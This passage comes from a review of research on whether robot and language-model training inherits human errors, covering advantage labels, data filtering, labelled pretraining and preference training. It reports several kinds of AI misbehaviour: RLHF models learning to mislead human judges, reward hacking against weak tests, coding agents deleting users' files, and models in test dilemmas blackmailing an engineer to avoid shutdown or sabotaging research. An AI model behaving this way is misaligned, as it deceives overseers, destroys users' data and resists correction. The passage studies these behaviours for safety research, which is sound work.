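Suppose the value function predicts that making a coffee will take 100 more steps. If it predicts only 30 more after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of schedule. If the robot instead fumbles a part during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 120, the advantage is −50 − 120 + 100 = −70. The value function can therefore locate a mistake without anyone pointing it out, as long as similar moments have usually led to delay or failure. In Amin and colleagues' examples, the predicted value drops when the robot makes a mistake.

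RECAP then adds a label for every action to the model's input. The label is "Advantage: positive" if the action's advantage is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always get the positive label, which Amin and colleagues say is reasonable if experts always correct well. The model trains on all the data, good and bad, and learns what people and robots do under each label. When the robot is put to work, its operators set the label to positive.

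An example shows why this can succeed where voting fails. Suppose 55% of the recorded actions in some situation follow a bad habit and 45% are careful. The value function labels 80% of the careful actions positive but only 10% of the habitual ones. Among the positive actions, the careful share is

0.45 × 0.8 / (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.1) = 87%

A model that learned these frequencies would act carefully 87% of the time when given the positive label, even though most of its examples show the habit. Without labels, the same model sampled at a low temperature would always follow the habit. RECAP can also exaggerate the label's effect on the model's behaviour, and doubling the label's strength would raise the share of careful actions to about 98%.

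Amin and colleagues tested the model on folding laundry, making espresso with a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. They compared it with earlier models trained only by imitation, and with a version of the same model that went through the first stage of RECAP and then learned each task from demonstrations alone. Adding the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled successful completions per hour on espresso and the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded at least 90% of the time on everything except the harder laundry task. It also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

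Some of the improvement came without people's corrections. On T-shirts and shorts, the robots practised with no corrections, and their successful completions per hour rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each. For boxes, each round had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with a person ready to intervene. Output fell after the first round but had doubled after the second.

One experiment targeted a single bad habit, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers laid the shirt flat in a position that often led the earlier model to make this error, and counted such attempts as failures. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the model succeeded 97% of the time. This is the clearest evidence here that a model can unlearn a specific error from results alone.

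The labels also worked better than two other ways of using the same data. One, a weighting method, achieved a reasonable success rate but made the robot much slower. Weighting methods throw away or nearly ignore much of the data, while RECAP uses the poor attempts as examples of what the label "negative" means.

These comparisons are all with other models, so they don't show that the robot made fewer errors than the people who demonstrated the tasks. RECAP's scoring could also discourage some kinds of care. Each step subtracts a point, so a precaution raises the expected score only if it saves more points than its steps subtract. Suppose a check takes ten steps and prevents a 1,000-point failure penalty once in 200 attempts. It saves five points on average but subtracts ten, so a perfect value function would give it a negative advantage. A larger penalty for failure would fix this example,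 but no penalty helps if the harm appears only after the attempt ends, or if the people marking attempts don't count it as a failure.

### Making the labels count

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALIGN* that methods like RECAP lose information both when they make a label and when they use it. To make the label, the program subtracts one uncertain prediction from another and compares the result with a threshold, so a small error can turn a positive label into a negative one. The label is then given as words in the instruction. These words pass through the large part of the model that handles images and language before they reach the part that produces movements, and by then they may have little effect.

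ALIGN replaces the subtraction with a classifier that predicts the label directly from two camera frames, and feeds the label into every layer of the part that produces movements. Wang and colleagues tested it on stacking bowls and hanging a key on a hook. For each task they used 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 that contained deliberate errors and retries but ended in success. Each version of the model had 30 attempts.

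| Training method | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, ordinary demonstrations only | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Plain imitation, all demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Labels made as in RECAP | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Labels from an earlier two-frame method | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| ALIGN's labels, given as words | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Full ALIGN | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Plain imitation did not clearly benefit from the extra demonstrations, even though they showed how to recover from errors. The same demonstrations were much more useful with ALIGN's labels. But the tests included few attempts. On the key task, full ALIGN succeeded 17 times and the best earlier labelling method succeeded 10 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The RECAP row also shows results for that method's labels alone, without the rounds of practice that improved Amin and colleagues' robots.

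ALIGN's labels measure progress more than care. The classifier was trained on pairs of frames from ordinary demonstrations, and a frame counted as progress if it came more than 30 frames after the other. The classifier can recognise a robot that is stuck or going backwards, but it would also label a hasty movement as progress if it brought the task closer to completion, even if the movement put something else at risk.

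### From robots to text

These methods need some record of how things turned out, and most text doesn't have one. When a robot tries to fold a shirt hundreds of times, a person can see whether each attempt worked. But a forum answer may recommend a command without anyone reporting what happened when they ran it, and a value function can't learn from that page that the command is dangerous.

Some text includes results. Chess transcripts record who won, developers can test programs, and version histories show which lines programmers later had to fix. An AI agent's work is even more like a robot's, since developers can run the same job many times in a copy of the real system and check what the agent changed. RECAP's approach should carry over most easily to such cases, provided developers check for damage as well as whether the agent finished the job.

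A value function trained on people's written accounts could learn inaccurate values, because people choose which results to write about. For example, they write about accidents far more often than about uneventful deletions, so the value function would greatly overestimate the danger of deleting a file, and a model that followed it might take needless precautions.

Noise is also a poor substitute for results when ranking text. Random actions make a robot perform its task badly, but random words mostly make a sentence unreadable. A reward learned from such a ranking would favor fluent writing, including fluent but careless advice.

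Developers can easily attach a quality label to a document before training on it. But if the text doesn't include results, a person or another model has to judge each action from the page alone. If a forum answer doesn't say whether a directory held the only copy of someone's files, the judge can't tell whether the advice to empty it was careless. Asking for good actions also works only if the training data contains some. If nobody in the text checks a directory before emptying it, the model won't learn to do it from a label.

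## Does removing or labelling flawed text before training help?

Developers can judge a document from its text even when they don't know how people's actions turned out. They can delete flawed documents or keep and label them. Training data can run to trillions of words, too many for people to read, so both methods depend on how well a program can detect flaws.

### How a quality filter works

The simplest filters apply fixed rules, such as discarding pages that repeat themselves or contain too few common English words. Most large collections also use a classifier, a small model that gives every document a score. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure. Developers choose a small set of documents they trust, such as Wikipedia articles, and a sample of ordinary web pages. The classifier learns to tell the two groups apart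 and then scores the whole collection, and the developers keep only the documents with the highest scores. An ideal classifier would give document x the score

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x))

where the two terms are the probabilities of the document in the trusted set and on the ordinary web. A document that is three times as probable in the trusted set scores 0.75.

Suppose developers had a classifier for carelessness, and 2% of a million documents were careless. The classifier catches 90% of the careless documents and wrongly removes 5% of the others. Of the 20,000 careless documents, 2,000 remain, along with 931,000 of the 980,000 good ones. The careless share has fallen from 2% to about 0.2%, at a cost of 49,000 good documents. In general, if c is the careless share at the start, d the share of careless documents caught and f the share of good ones wrongly removed, the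 share that remains is

c(1 − d) / (c(1 − d) + (1 − c)(1 − f))

The filter deletes 2.7 good documents for every careless one. If 0.1% of the documents were careless, the same classifier would delete about 55 good ones for each careless one, so filtering out rare errors means losing a lot of good text, even if the errors are serious.

The average also doesn't show which errors remain. Suppose 18,000 of the careless documents are sloppy forum posts, and the other 2,000 are polished guides that all leave out the same backup step. A classifier that catches every post and misses every guide catches 90% of the careless documents. But a model trained on the remaining text will leave out the step as often as before when it writes that kind of guide. Sampling at a low temperature won't help either if most of these guides leave out the step.

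### Careless text can be well written

Existing filters mostly respond to style and subject, according to Nait Saada and colleagues. They tested whether the classifier's scores measure quality in a stricter sense, in which training on cleaner text should help a model even with messier text, and the scores failed the test. Filtering still improved models' results on exam-style questions, although the models often became no better at predicting the trusted documents as a whole. The questions mainly resembled the highest-scoring trusted documents, which were the least like ordinary web pages.

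Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. They then scored both versions with three widely used filters. All three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. Depending on the filter, about 5% to 7% of pages went from a failing score to a passing one. The rewriting would presumably improve a page's prose without correcting any careless advice in it.

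These filters were trained on scores that a larger language model gave to sample pages. When people scored 100 of the pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's on the five-point scale. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

Carelessness is harder to detect than bad style because the harm often depends on circumstances the text doesn't show, as with the advice to empty a directory. A checker can detect that a program requests data from a website without a time limit, and so may wait forever for an answer, but not whether the program ran once on a student's laptop or handles appointments for a hospital.

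### Deleting flawed code

Automatic checkers can find some flaws in code, so researchers can delete the flawed examples and see what changes. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 4.4 million Python functions from public projects. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known bad patterns, found a problem in 5% of them, and another 0.8% weren't valid Python. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, on all the functions and another copy on only the clean ones. Each copy then wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions.

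The model trained on everything had problems in 5.9% of the functions it wrote, compared with 2.2% for the model trained on clean code. The two models solved about the same share of a separate set of programming problems (51% and 50%), so deleting the flawed code didn't measurably reduce programming ability. This is better evidence that models inherit flaws from their training data than the comparisons of bugs that models had or hadn't seen in training, because here the researchers chose what to remove.

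The improvement was uneven. The table gives the approximate number of problems of each kind, calculated from the totals and percentages in the study.

| Kind of problem | Trained on all functions | Trained on clean functions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor practice, such as setting no time limit | 18,400 | 4,600 | 75% |
| Hard-to-maintain code | 47,900 | 13,800 | 71% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | 45% |
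| Incorrect behaviour | 1,900 | 1,300 | 32% |

The two kinds most likely to do serious harm fell the least. The model may have learned some of these flaws during its original training on 2 trillion tokens, which was the same in both cases.

Deleting invalid code from the training data lowered the share of invalid functions in the models' output only slightly, from 7.1% to 6.7%. Less than 1% of the training functions had been invalid, so most of these errors were probably not copied from the data. The model trained on the unfiltered data also often wrote "if" statements that do the same thing whether or not the condition holds, which people rarely do.

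The study used Semgrep both to select what to delete and to evaluate the result, so it can't show what happened to flaws that Semgrep misses. Developers also can't assume that cleaning the data will fix every flaw that resembles a human one. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026), a review of 114 papers on flawed code, lists training data as one cause alongside the model's design, its later training and the prompt. It calls for more controlled studies of what causes which flaw.

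### The cost of throwing text away

Filtering also leaves less text to learn from. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that, with enough computing power, training on unfiltered text worked best. The researchers took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. The smallest models predicted text better after training on most of these versions than after training on the unfiltered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they trained on it for long enough.

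Even pages with their words deliberately put in random order eventually improved the predictions of a large model, with 330 million parameters, when they were added to its training data. This may be because scrambled text still shows which words appear together, such as "France" and "Paris".

Filtering still makes sense for current models. Mohri and colleagues estimate that a developer using all 240 trillion tokens of their version of the archive would need about 10^30 arithmetic operations before training on unfiltered text worked better than training on text selected by one standard filter. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run for which they cite an estimate.

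Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text. A model predicts human text best when it errs as often as people do, so the results don't show how careful the models were. They also expect consistent falsehoods to do harm that junk doesn't. For example, a model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen should learn that falsehood. This agrees with Krestnikov's finding that training favours the right answer over random errors but not over a consistent false rule.

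They argue that such falsehoods are rare in Common Crawl. In a search for pages related to exam questions in four subjects, pages that supported the right answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it. This is reassuring about facts in astronomy or biology, but it reveals little about careless habits, because people who neglect backups rarely write a page arguing against them and usually just leave out that step.

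Removing only the flawed parts of a document would waste less good text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models. Filtering individual tokens reduced that knowledge as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. A developer could remove one careless command from a good tutorial this way, if a classifier could find it.

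A general habit may be harder to filter out than a body of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that lacked this knowledge and were hard to retrain to acquire it. Filtering out toxic or generally harmful text did not give the same lasting protection against toxic output or attempts to comply with harmful requests. The paper suggests that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents. By that reasoning, filtering might remove a model's knowledge of a particular dangerous command, but a tendency to act without checking could come from almost anywhere in the data.

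### Labelling instead of deleting

A label lets the model learn from flawed text without imitating it by default. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a program scored each sentence or line of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict the marked text as usual. To generate text, the researchers prompted it with the "good" marker. Amin and colleagues' advantage labels for robots follow the same principle but are based on how the robot's attempts turned out.

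In the example of a million documents, the classifier would label 933,000 as good, including 2,000 careless ones. A perfect imitator given the "good" label would therefore write a careless document 0.2% of the time, the same as if the developers had deleted the 67,000 documents labelled as bad. Labelling doesn't help with the careless documents that the classifier missed, but it lets the model also learn from those 67,000 documents, 49,000 of which are fine.

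Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as phone numbers, and following PEP8, the official style guide for Python code. The labels cut unwanted content by up to about a factor of ten. For example, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Prompts designed to provoke bad output still worked to some extent, and they worked better the longer an automated search for them ran.

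Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted content on every task, and it did better than labelling on code style. But on personal information and code style, filtering moved the models' predictions further from those of a much stronger model than any other method did, which the researchers took as a sign of lost ability. Labelling gave the best overall balance between reducing unwanted content and keeping ability, although filtered models did better on one test of writing working code.

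Korbak and colleagues labelled single sentences or lines but filtered whole documents, so one bad paragraph could remove a whole page from the filtered model's training data. This comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the flawed text. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a finer filter might have narrowed the gap.

The researchers also trained models on unlabelled text and introduced the labels only later. On personal information, models trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, where lower is better. Models given labels from halfway through training scored 0.0018, and those given labels only for the last tenth scored 0.0023. Labels from the start worked best on all three tasks, which suggests that models learn good behaviour from the beginning more easily than they unlearn bad behaviour.

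More recent evidence is less clear. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested models trained on extra text that portrayed AI positively. For some of these models, the researchers also filtered other discussion of AI out of the training data. The filtering helped slightly at first, but most of the benefit disappeared after later training. These models were learning how an AI should behave, so the result may not apply to careless errors.

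None of Korbak and colleagues' three tasks measures carelessness. PEP8 covers things like spacing and line length, and code that fully follows it can still delete the wrong file. In each task, a program can recognise the flaw from the text, and the same program both labelled the training text and scored the models' output.

### Keeping bad examples on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a reason to keep flawed text even without labels. They trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity on one test, where 100 is the worst score.

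| Later treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39 | 38 |
| Preference training | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering of the model's internal activity | 36 | 16 |

Li and colleagues found that training a model on more toxic text made it more toxic before any correction, but also easier to correct. The model represented toxicity more distinctly, so a correction could target it with less effect on anything else. This benefit shrank when toxic text made up much more than 10% of the training data.

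A model might similarly need to see careless acts to recognise and avoid them. Li and colleagues suggest testing other kinds of unwanted text, but their experiments cover only toxicity. Toxicity is usually visible in the words, so a model can learn to recognise an insult from the insult alone, but it would need text that mentions what a deletion destroyed to recognise the deletion as careless.

### Errors followed by corrections

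Text can also show an error and its correction together. Ye and colleagues tested this with their computer-generated arithmetic problems. Models trained only on correct solutions to these problems tended to start on quantities they couldn't yet work out. The researchers inserted errors of this kind into the training solutions, each followed immediately by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step. In the version with the most errors, about half of the steps had one before them.

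The models became more accurate, even though they trained on the same amount of text and so saw fewer problems. On one set of the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 94%. The table shows the average over all the tests, including easier ones.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 91.8% |
| Corrected errors from the start, in about a fifth of steps | 96.2% |
| Corrected errors from the start, in about half of steps | 97.5% |
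| Correct solutions, then light fine-tuning on corrected errors | 85.2–92.9% |
| Correct solutions, then full fine-tuning on corrected errors | 96.9% |

The models seldom repeated the errors in their training data. When about a fifth of the solution steps in that data contained an error, the model went back to correct an error fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Because the errors were random, the model mostly avoided them when it favoured its most probable outputs. If half of the steps had contained the same error, as with a common human habit, the model would probably have repeated it.

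Full fine-tuning taught the models to correct errors, but it took as much text as the original training. Light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, produced little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse.

After a very small adjustment, a model trained only on correct solutions could tell with 99% accuracy whether a step was premature. But having it try again whenever it detected an error raised its accuracy on the hardest problems only from 78% to about 80%, so a model can be good at noticing errors and still be poor at finding the right step.

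Real text with corrected errors is scarce, so Ye and colleagues also tried a substitute that was easier to make. They copied the start of a later step into an earlier position and marked it as an error, without checking whether it was one. Average accuracy was 95.5% with these fake errors at about a tenth of the steps, but fell to around 75% with them at about half.

Ye and colleagues don't claim that their data would directly improve commercial models. The program that generated the problems could identify exactly which steps were wrong, and every real error was followed immediately by a correction. Version histories of code are the closest equivalent outside the laboratory, but a correction may come months after the bug, and nobody marks the bugs that remain. The method also suits tasks like arithmetic, where an error does no harm if the model corrects it before giving its answer. An agent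 that deletes a database can't undo the deletion by writing that it made a mistake.

### When flawed code teaches more than the flaw

Training on flawed examples can also change unrelated behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisits an experiment that Betley and others published in 2025. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

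This didn't seem to happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The code was the same, but the assistant was now doing what the user wanted. Betley and colleagues suggested that the examples therefore no longer implied an assistant with bad intentions. However, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained with the teaching context still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without it.

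The wider bad behaviour didn't always go away either. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained with the legitimate context gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions. But when the researchers worded the questions like the training examples, with a remark about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were bad. GPT-4o gave bad answers only 0.3% of the time.

Diluting the insecure code with good conversations had a similar result. When 20% of the examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code. A test with only ordinary questions would therefore have missed nearly all of the bad behaviour. Some of it remained with the Python prompts even when only 5% of the examples were insecure.

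Human slips may not have this effect. The assistant in these examples always supplied insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it, which looks more like malice than carelessness. If the models were responding to apparent bad intentions, an occasional forgotten check in otherwise helpful code should do much less damage. Improta and colleagues trained models on such code, but tested only the functions the models wrote.

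The experiments suggest a weakness in labelling, because a label also ties behaviour to a context. Dubiński and colleagues trained models with an instruction that accounted for the unwanted behaviour, hoping the behaviour would disappear when the instruction was removed. It often did, but similar instructions, and some with the opposite meaning, could bring it back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes the same problem with a special token that marks text as quarantined: other cues nearby can reactivate what the model learned from that text. For a model trained with "good" and "bad" labels, a project full of careless code might be such a cue, even when the prompt starts with the "good" label.

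## Does preference training remove inherited errors or add new ones?

Preference training works on the model's own outputs, rather than on the human-written text that filters and labels work on. It can therefore reduce an error that every filter missed, but only if whoever compares the outputs can tell that something is wrong.

### From comparisons to a changed model

Developers usually begin with a model they have already fine-tuned on good examples. It writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and people (or other models) mark which answers are better. A reward model then learns to predict these choices, using the same loss that T-REX uses for ranked demonstrations. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards.

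A language model trained on reward alone could drift towards strange outputs that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

For each output, the new model's probability can be divided by the starting model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the new model's outputs, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

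If training finds the best possible balance, the new model gives each output y the probability

p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat this as updating a belief: the starting model supplies the prior probabilities, and the reward acts as evidence.

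A model that learned a careless action from people might perform it 2% of the time. If that action's reward is 3β lower than the careful one's, the formula multiplies its odds by e^−3, or about 0.05, and its rate falls to about 0.1%. The same gap would cut a habit that 55% of people share to about 6%, whereas sampling at a low temperature would make the model follow that habit every time. If raters never notice the harm, and the two actions look equally good otherwise, the gap is zero and the rate stays at 2%. If the careless action earns 3β more, perhaps because it is quicker, its rate rises to 29%.

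The size of the gap depends on how often raters prefer the careful action. If they prefer it in a share v of comparisons, the reward model's gap is ln(v/(1 − v)), so training multiplies the odds of the careful action by

(v/(1 − v))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. If raters notice the harm in one comparison out of ten and otherwise choose at random, they prefer the careful action 55% of the time. Training then multiplies the odds of the careful action by about 7.4, which cuts the careless rate from 2% to about 0.3%. Inattentive raters can therefore still make a model more careful. But if nobody notices the harm, and 55% of choices favour the careless action because it is shorter, its rate rises from 2% to 13%. A small β averages out raters' random errors and magnifies the errors they share, just as a low temperature does with demonstrators' errors.

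Real training only approximates this optimum, and a reward model may incorrectly score answers unlike those people compared. These figures are therefore more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Errors that raters reward

In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used preference training to teach models to summarise Reddit posts. Raters preferred the results both to summaries written by people and to those of much larger models trained only by imitation. The models could outdo the people they had learned from because recognising a good summary is easier than writing one. However, the raters' preferences were also the main measure of success, and that measure can't detect errors that raters overlook.

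Raters also have preferences unrelated to quality. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 23 features to label pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, raters somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs and biases. They also favoured truthful answers, so the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

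Later work narrows the claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) scored answers in three such datasets by how much they validated the user, taking into account whether the user's claim was correct. The preferred answers validated the user slightly more on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. The pressure to agree varies with the subject, the validity of the claim and the instructions given to raters.

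A weak preference can still do harm, because optimisation can magnify it. If a model flatters the user in 10% of answers to a certain kind of question, and raters prefer the flattering answer 55% of the time, the formula with β = 0.1 gives a share of 45% after training.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common form of preference training, affects people's ability to find errors. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. For each task, the researchers paid people to judge the model's outputs on 250 questions, from before and after training, with a bonus for correct judgments. The judges had 3 minutes per answer and 10 per program, and could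 run the programs.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the question task. One learned from Chatbot Arena, where the public compares chatbots' answers, and the other learned from judgements people had made, without a time limit, of answers and arguments of this kind. The table shows how training changed people's judgements.

| | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
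|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in how often people approved the output | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| How often people judged wrongly, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| How often people approved wrong outputs, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, people were worse than chance at judging whether the trained model's answers were correct.

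The models had learned to argue better for wrong answers by selecting or inventing favourable evidence, or by using subtle fallacies. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people usually check for, but still failed in other ways. A developer who looked only for familiar human mistakes would have concluded that the training worked.

The models had 7 billion parameters and the judges worked under time pressure, so the figures don't carry over to current systems. But the study shows that ordinary preference training can produce this effect without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on these models.

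Some of the resulting errors come from people without being inherited errors. It is enough that raters failed to see them.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers can avoid using raters when software can test the result. A persuasive explanation doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests. But this kind of reward covers only what the tests check.

In their programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests supplied with each problem. This reward stood in for the judgement of people, who in a trial wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Each problem came with about 34 tests, and a program had to pass all of them to count as correct. Training produced programs that satisfied the people checking them but failed some of the other tests.

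When a model acts as an agent, its evaluation may not check for the damage it does. For example, a task might have a careful method that passes the final test 90% of the time, because it sometimes runs out of time, and a shortcut that deletes other people's files and passes 95% of the time. The shortcut's expected reward is higher by 0.05. If β is 0.02, that gap is 2.5β, which raises the shortcut's rate from the 2% the model learned from people to 20%, even if nobody misjudges anything.

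The remedy is to make the reward account for damage, and OpenAI has done this for one kind of damage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes the user had made during the job. OpenAI therefore trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while it worked, and rewarded the model for not undoing them.

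The new model scored 0.75 on a test of whether models preserve such edits, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. The gain is modest, and the models differed in other ways, so the training may not account for all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training and a new instruction in the agent program for the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

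OpenAI tried to do without extra cautious instructions for its next model, GPT-5.6. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares three sizes of the model with GPT-5.5 on tasks where a tester deliberately inserts conflicting changes.

| Model | Preserved the user's data | Preserved it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
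| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The second column matters because a model could avoid overwriting data by doing nothing. On the combined measure, Sol did as well as its predecessor. This test, like the others built around problem situations, doesn't represent ordinary jobs, so a score of 0.83 doesn't mean that the model overwrites data in 17% of them.

The same system card reports that in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although rarely in absolute terms. Soon after its release, some users lost files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), explained that the model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the setting that normally holds the location of the user's files. It then deleted the original folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given the agent full access and switched off its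 protections. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI knew of "a handful" of cases and responded by adding safeguards and advising users to choose safer settings.

A model that OpenAI had trained to preserve users' edits could still erase their home folder, much like the agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection that mishandled a tilde. OpenAI had rewarded the model for preserving edits, but the reward probably didn't cover confusing folder names. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, the model's successor from September 2026, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data or exceed its access. Such results make it plausible that developers can reduce this kind of carelessness through training, but they come from comparing whole models, so they don't show which changes helped.

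### Teaching cases or teaching reasons

Nobody can write a reward for every accident in advance, so it matters how far training on some situations carries over to others. The best evidence of this concerns deliberate misconduct. In fictional dilemmas that Anthropic used for tests published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's own models did this and compared ways of removing the behavior.

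They mainly blame a gap in Claude 4's preference training, nearly all of which used ordinary conversations without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting where the model could act, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and continued the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI. Many such stories end badly. In one of the scenarios, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. On this account, preference training had left the inherited behaviour in place and suppressed it only in the situations that the training included.

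Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test dilemmas, keeping only examples in which the assistant behaved well. This helped surprisingly little, but it helped much more when the assistant in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its values. They then tried quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The table shows the average rate of misconduct over three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

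| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each piece before training to fit the principles Anthropic set for it, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19%.

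Selecting examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for preference training gave an even worse result than the 15% in the table. Kutasov and colleagues think that this reward model, like Claude itself, had not learned well how an assistant should behave in such settings.

Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test also improved the model's score more than its overall behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models did.

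The researchers also trained the model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories of AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and further reinforcement learning didn't undo the improvement. This is some evidence that the behaviour came from text, although removing bad stories would be a stronger test.

Blackmail differs from carelessness because a model that threatens an engineer has taken the consequences into account, while one that wipes a folder may not have considered them. Equivalent training for careless errors might teach a model to advise people on deletions and explain why they should make a backup first. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that models can judge an action forbidden and still prefer it, which gives some reason to doubt that this would work, since advice is a kind of judgement. But they adjusted the internal activity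 of finished models, whereas Kutasov and colleagues retrained theirs and found that training on advice did change actions.

### Is imitation a safeguard?

All these methods reduce a model's human errors by making it less like the people it learned from. But some researchers think that a model's resemblance to people protects against at least the worst outcomes.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced imitator of people would be unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept everyone's death if they had such control. A system that did both would be easy to tell from a real person, whereas imitators are trained to be hard to distinguish from people. Cohen and Hutter contrast this with reinforcement learning for long-term goals, which trains a system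 to be as competent as possible, whether or not its methods are human.

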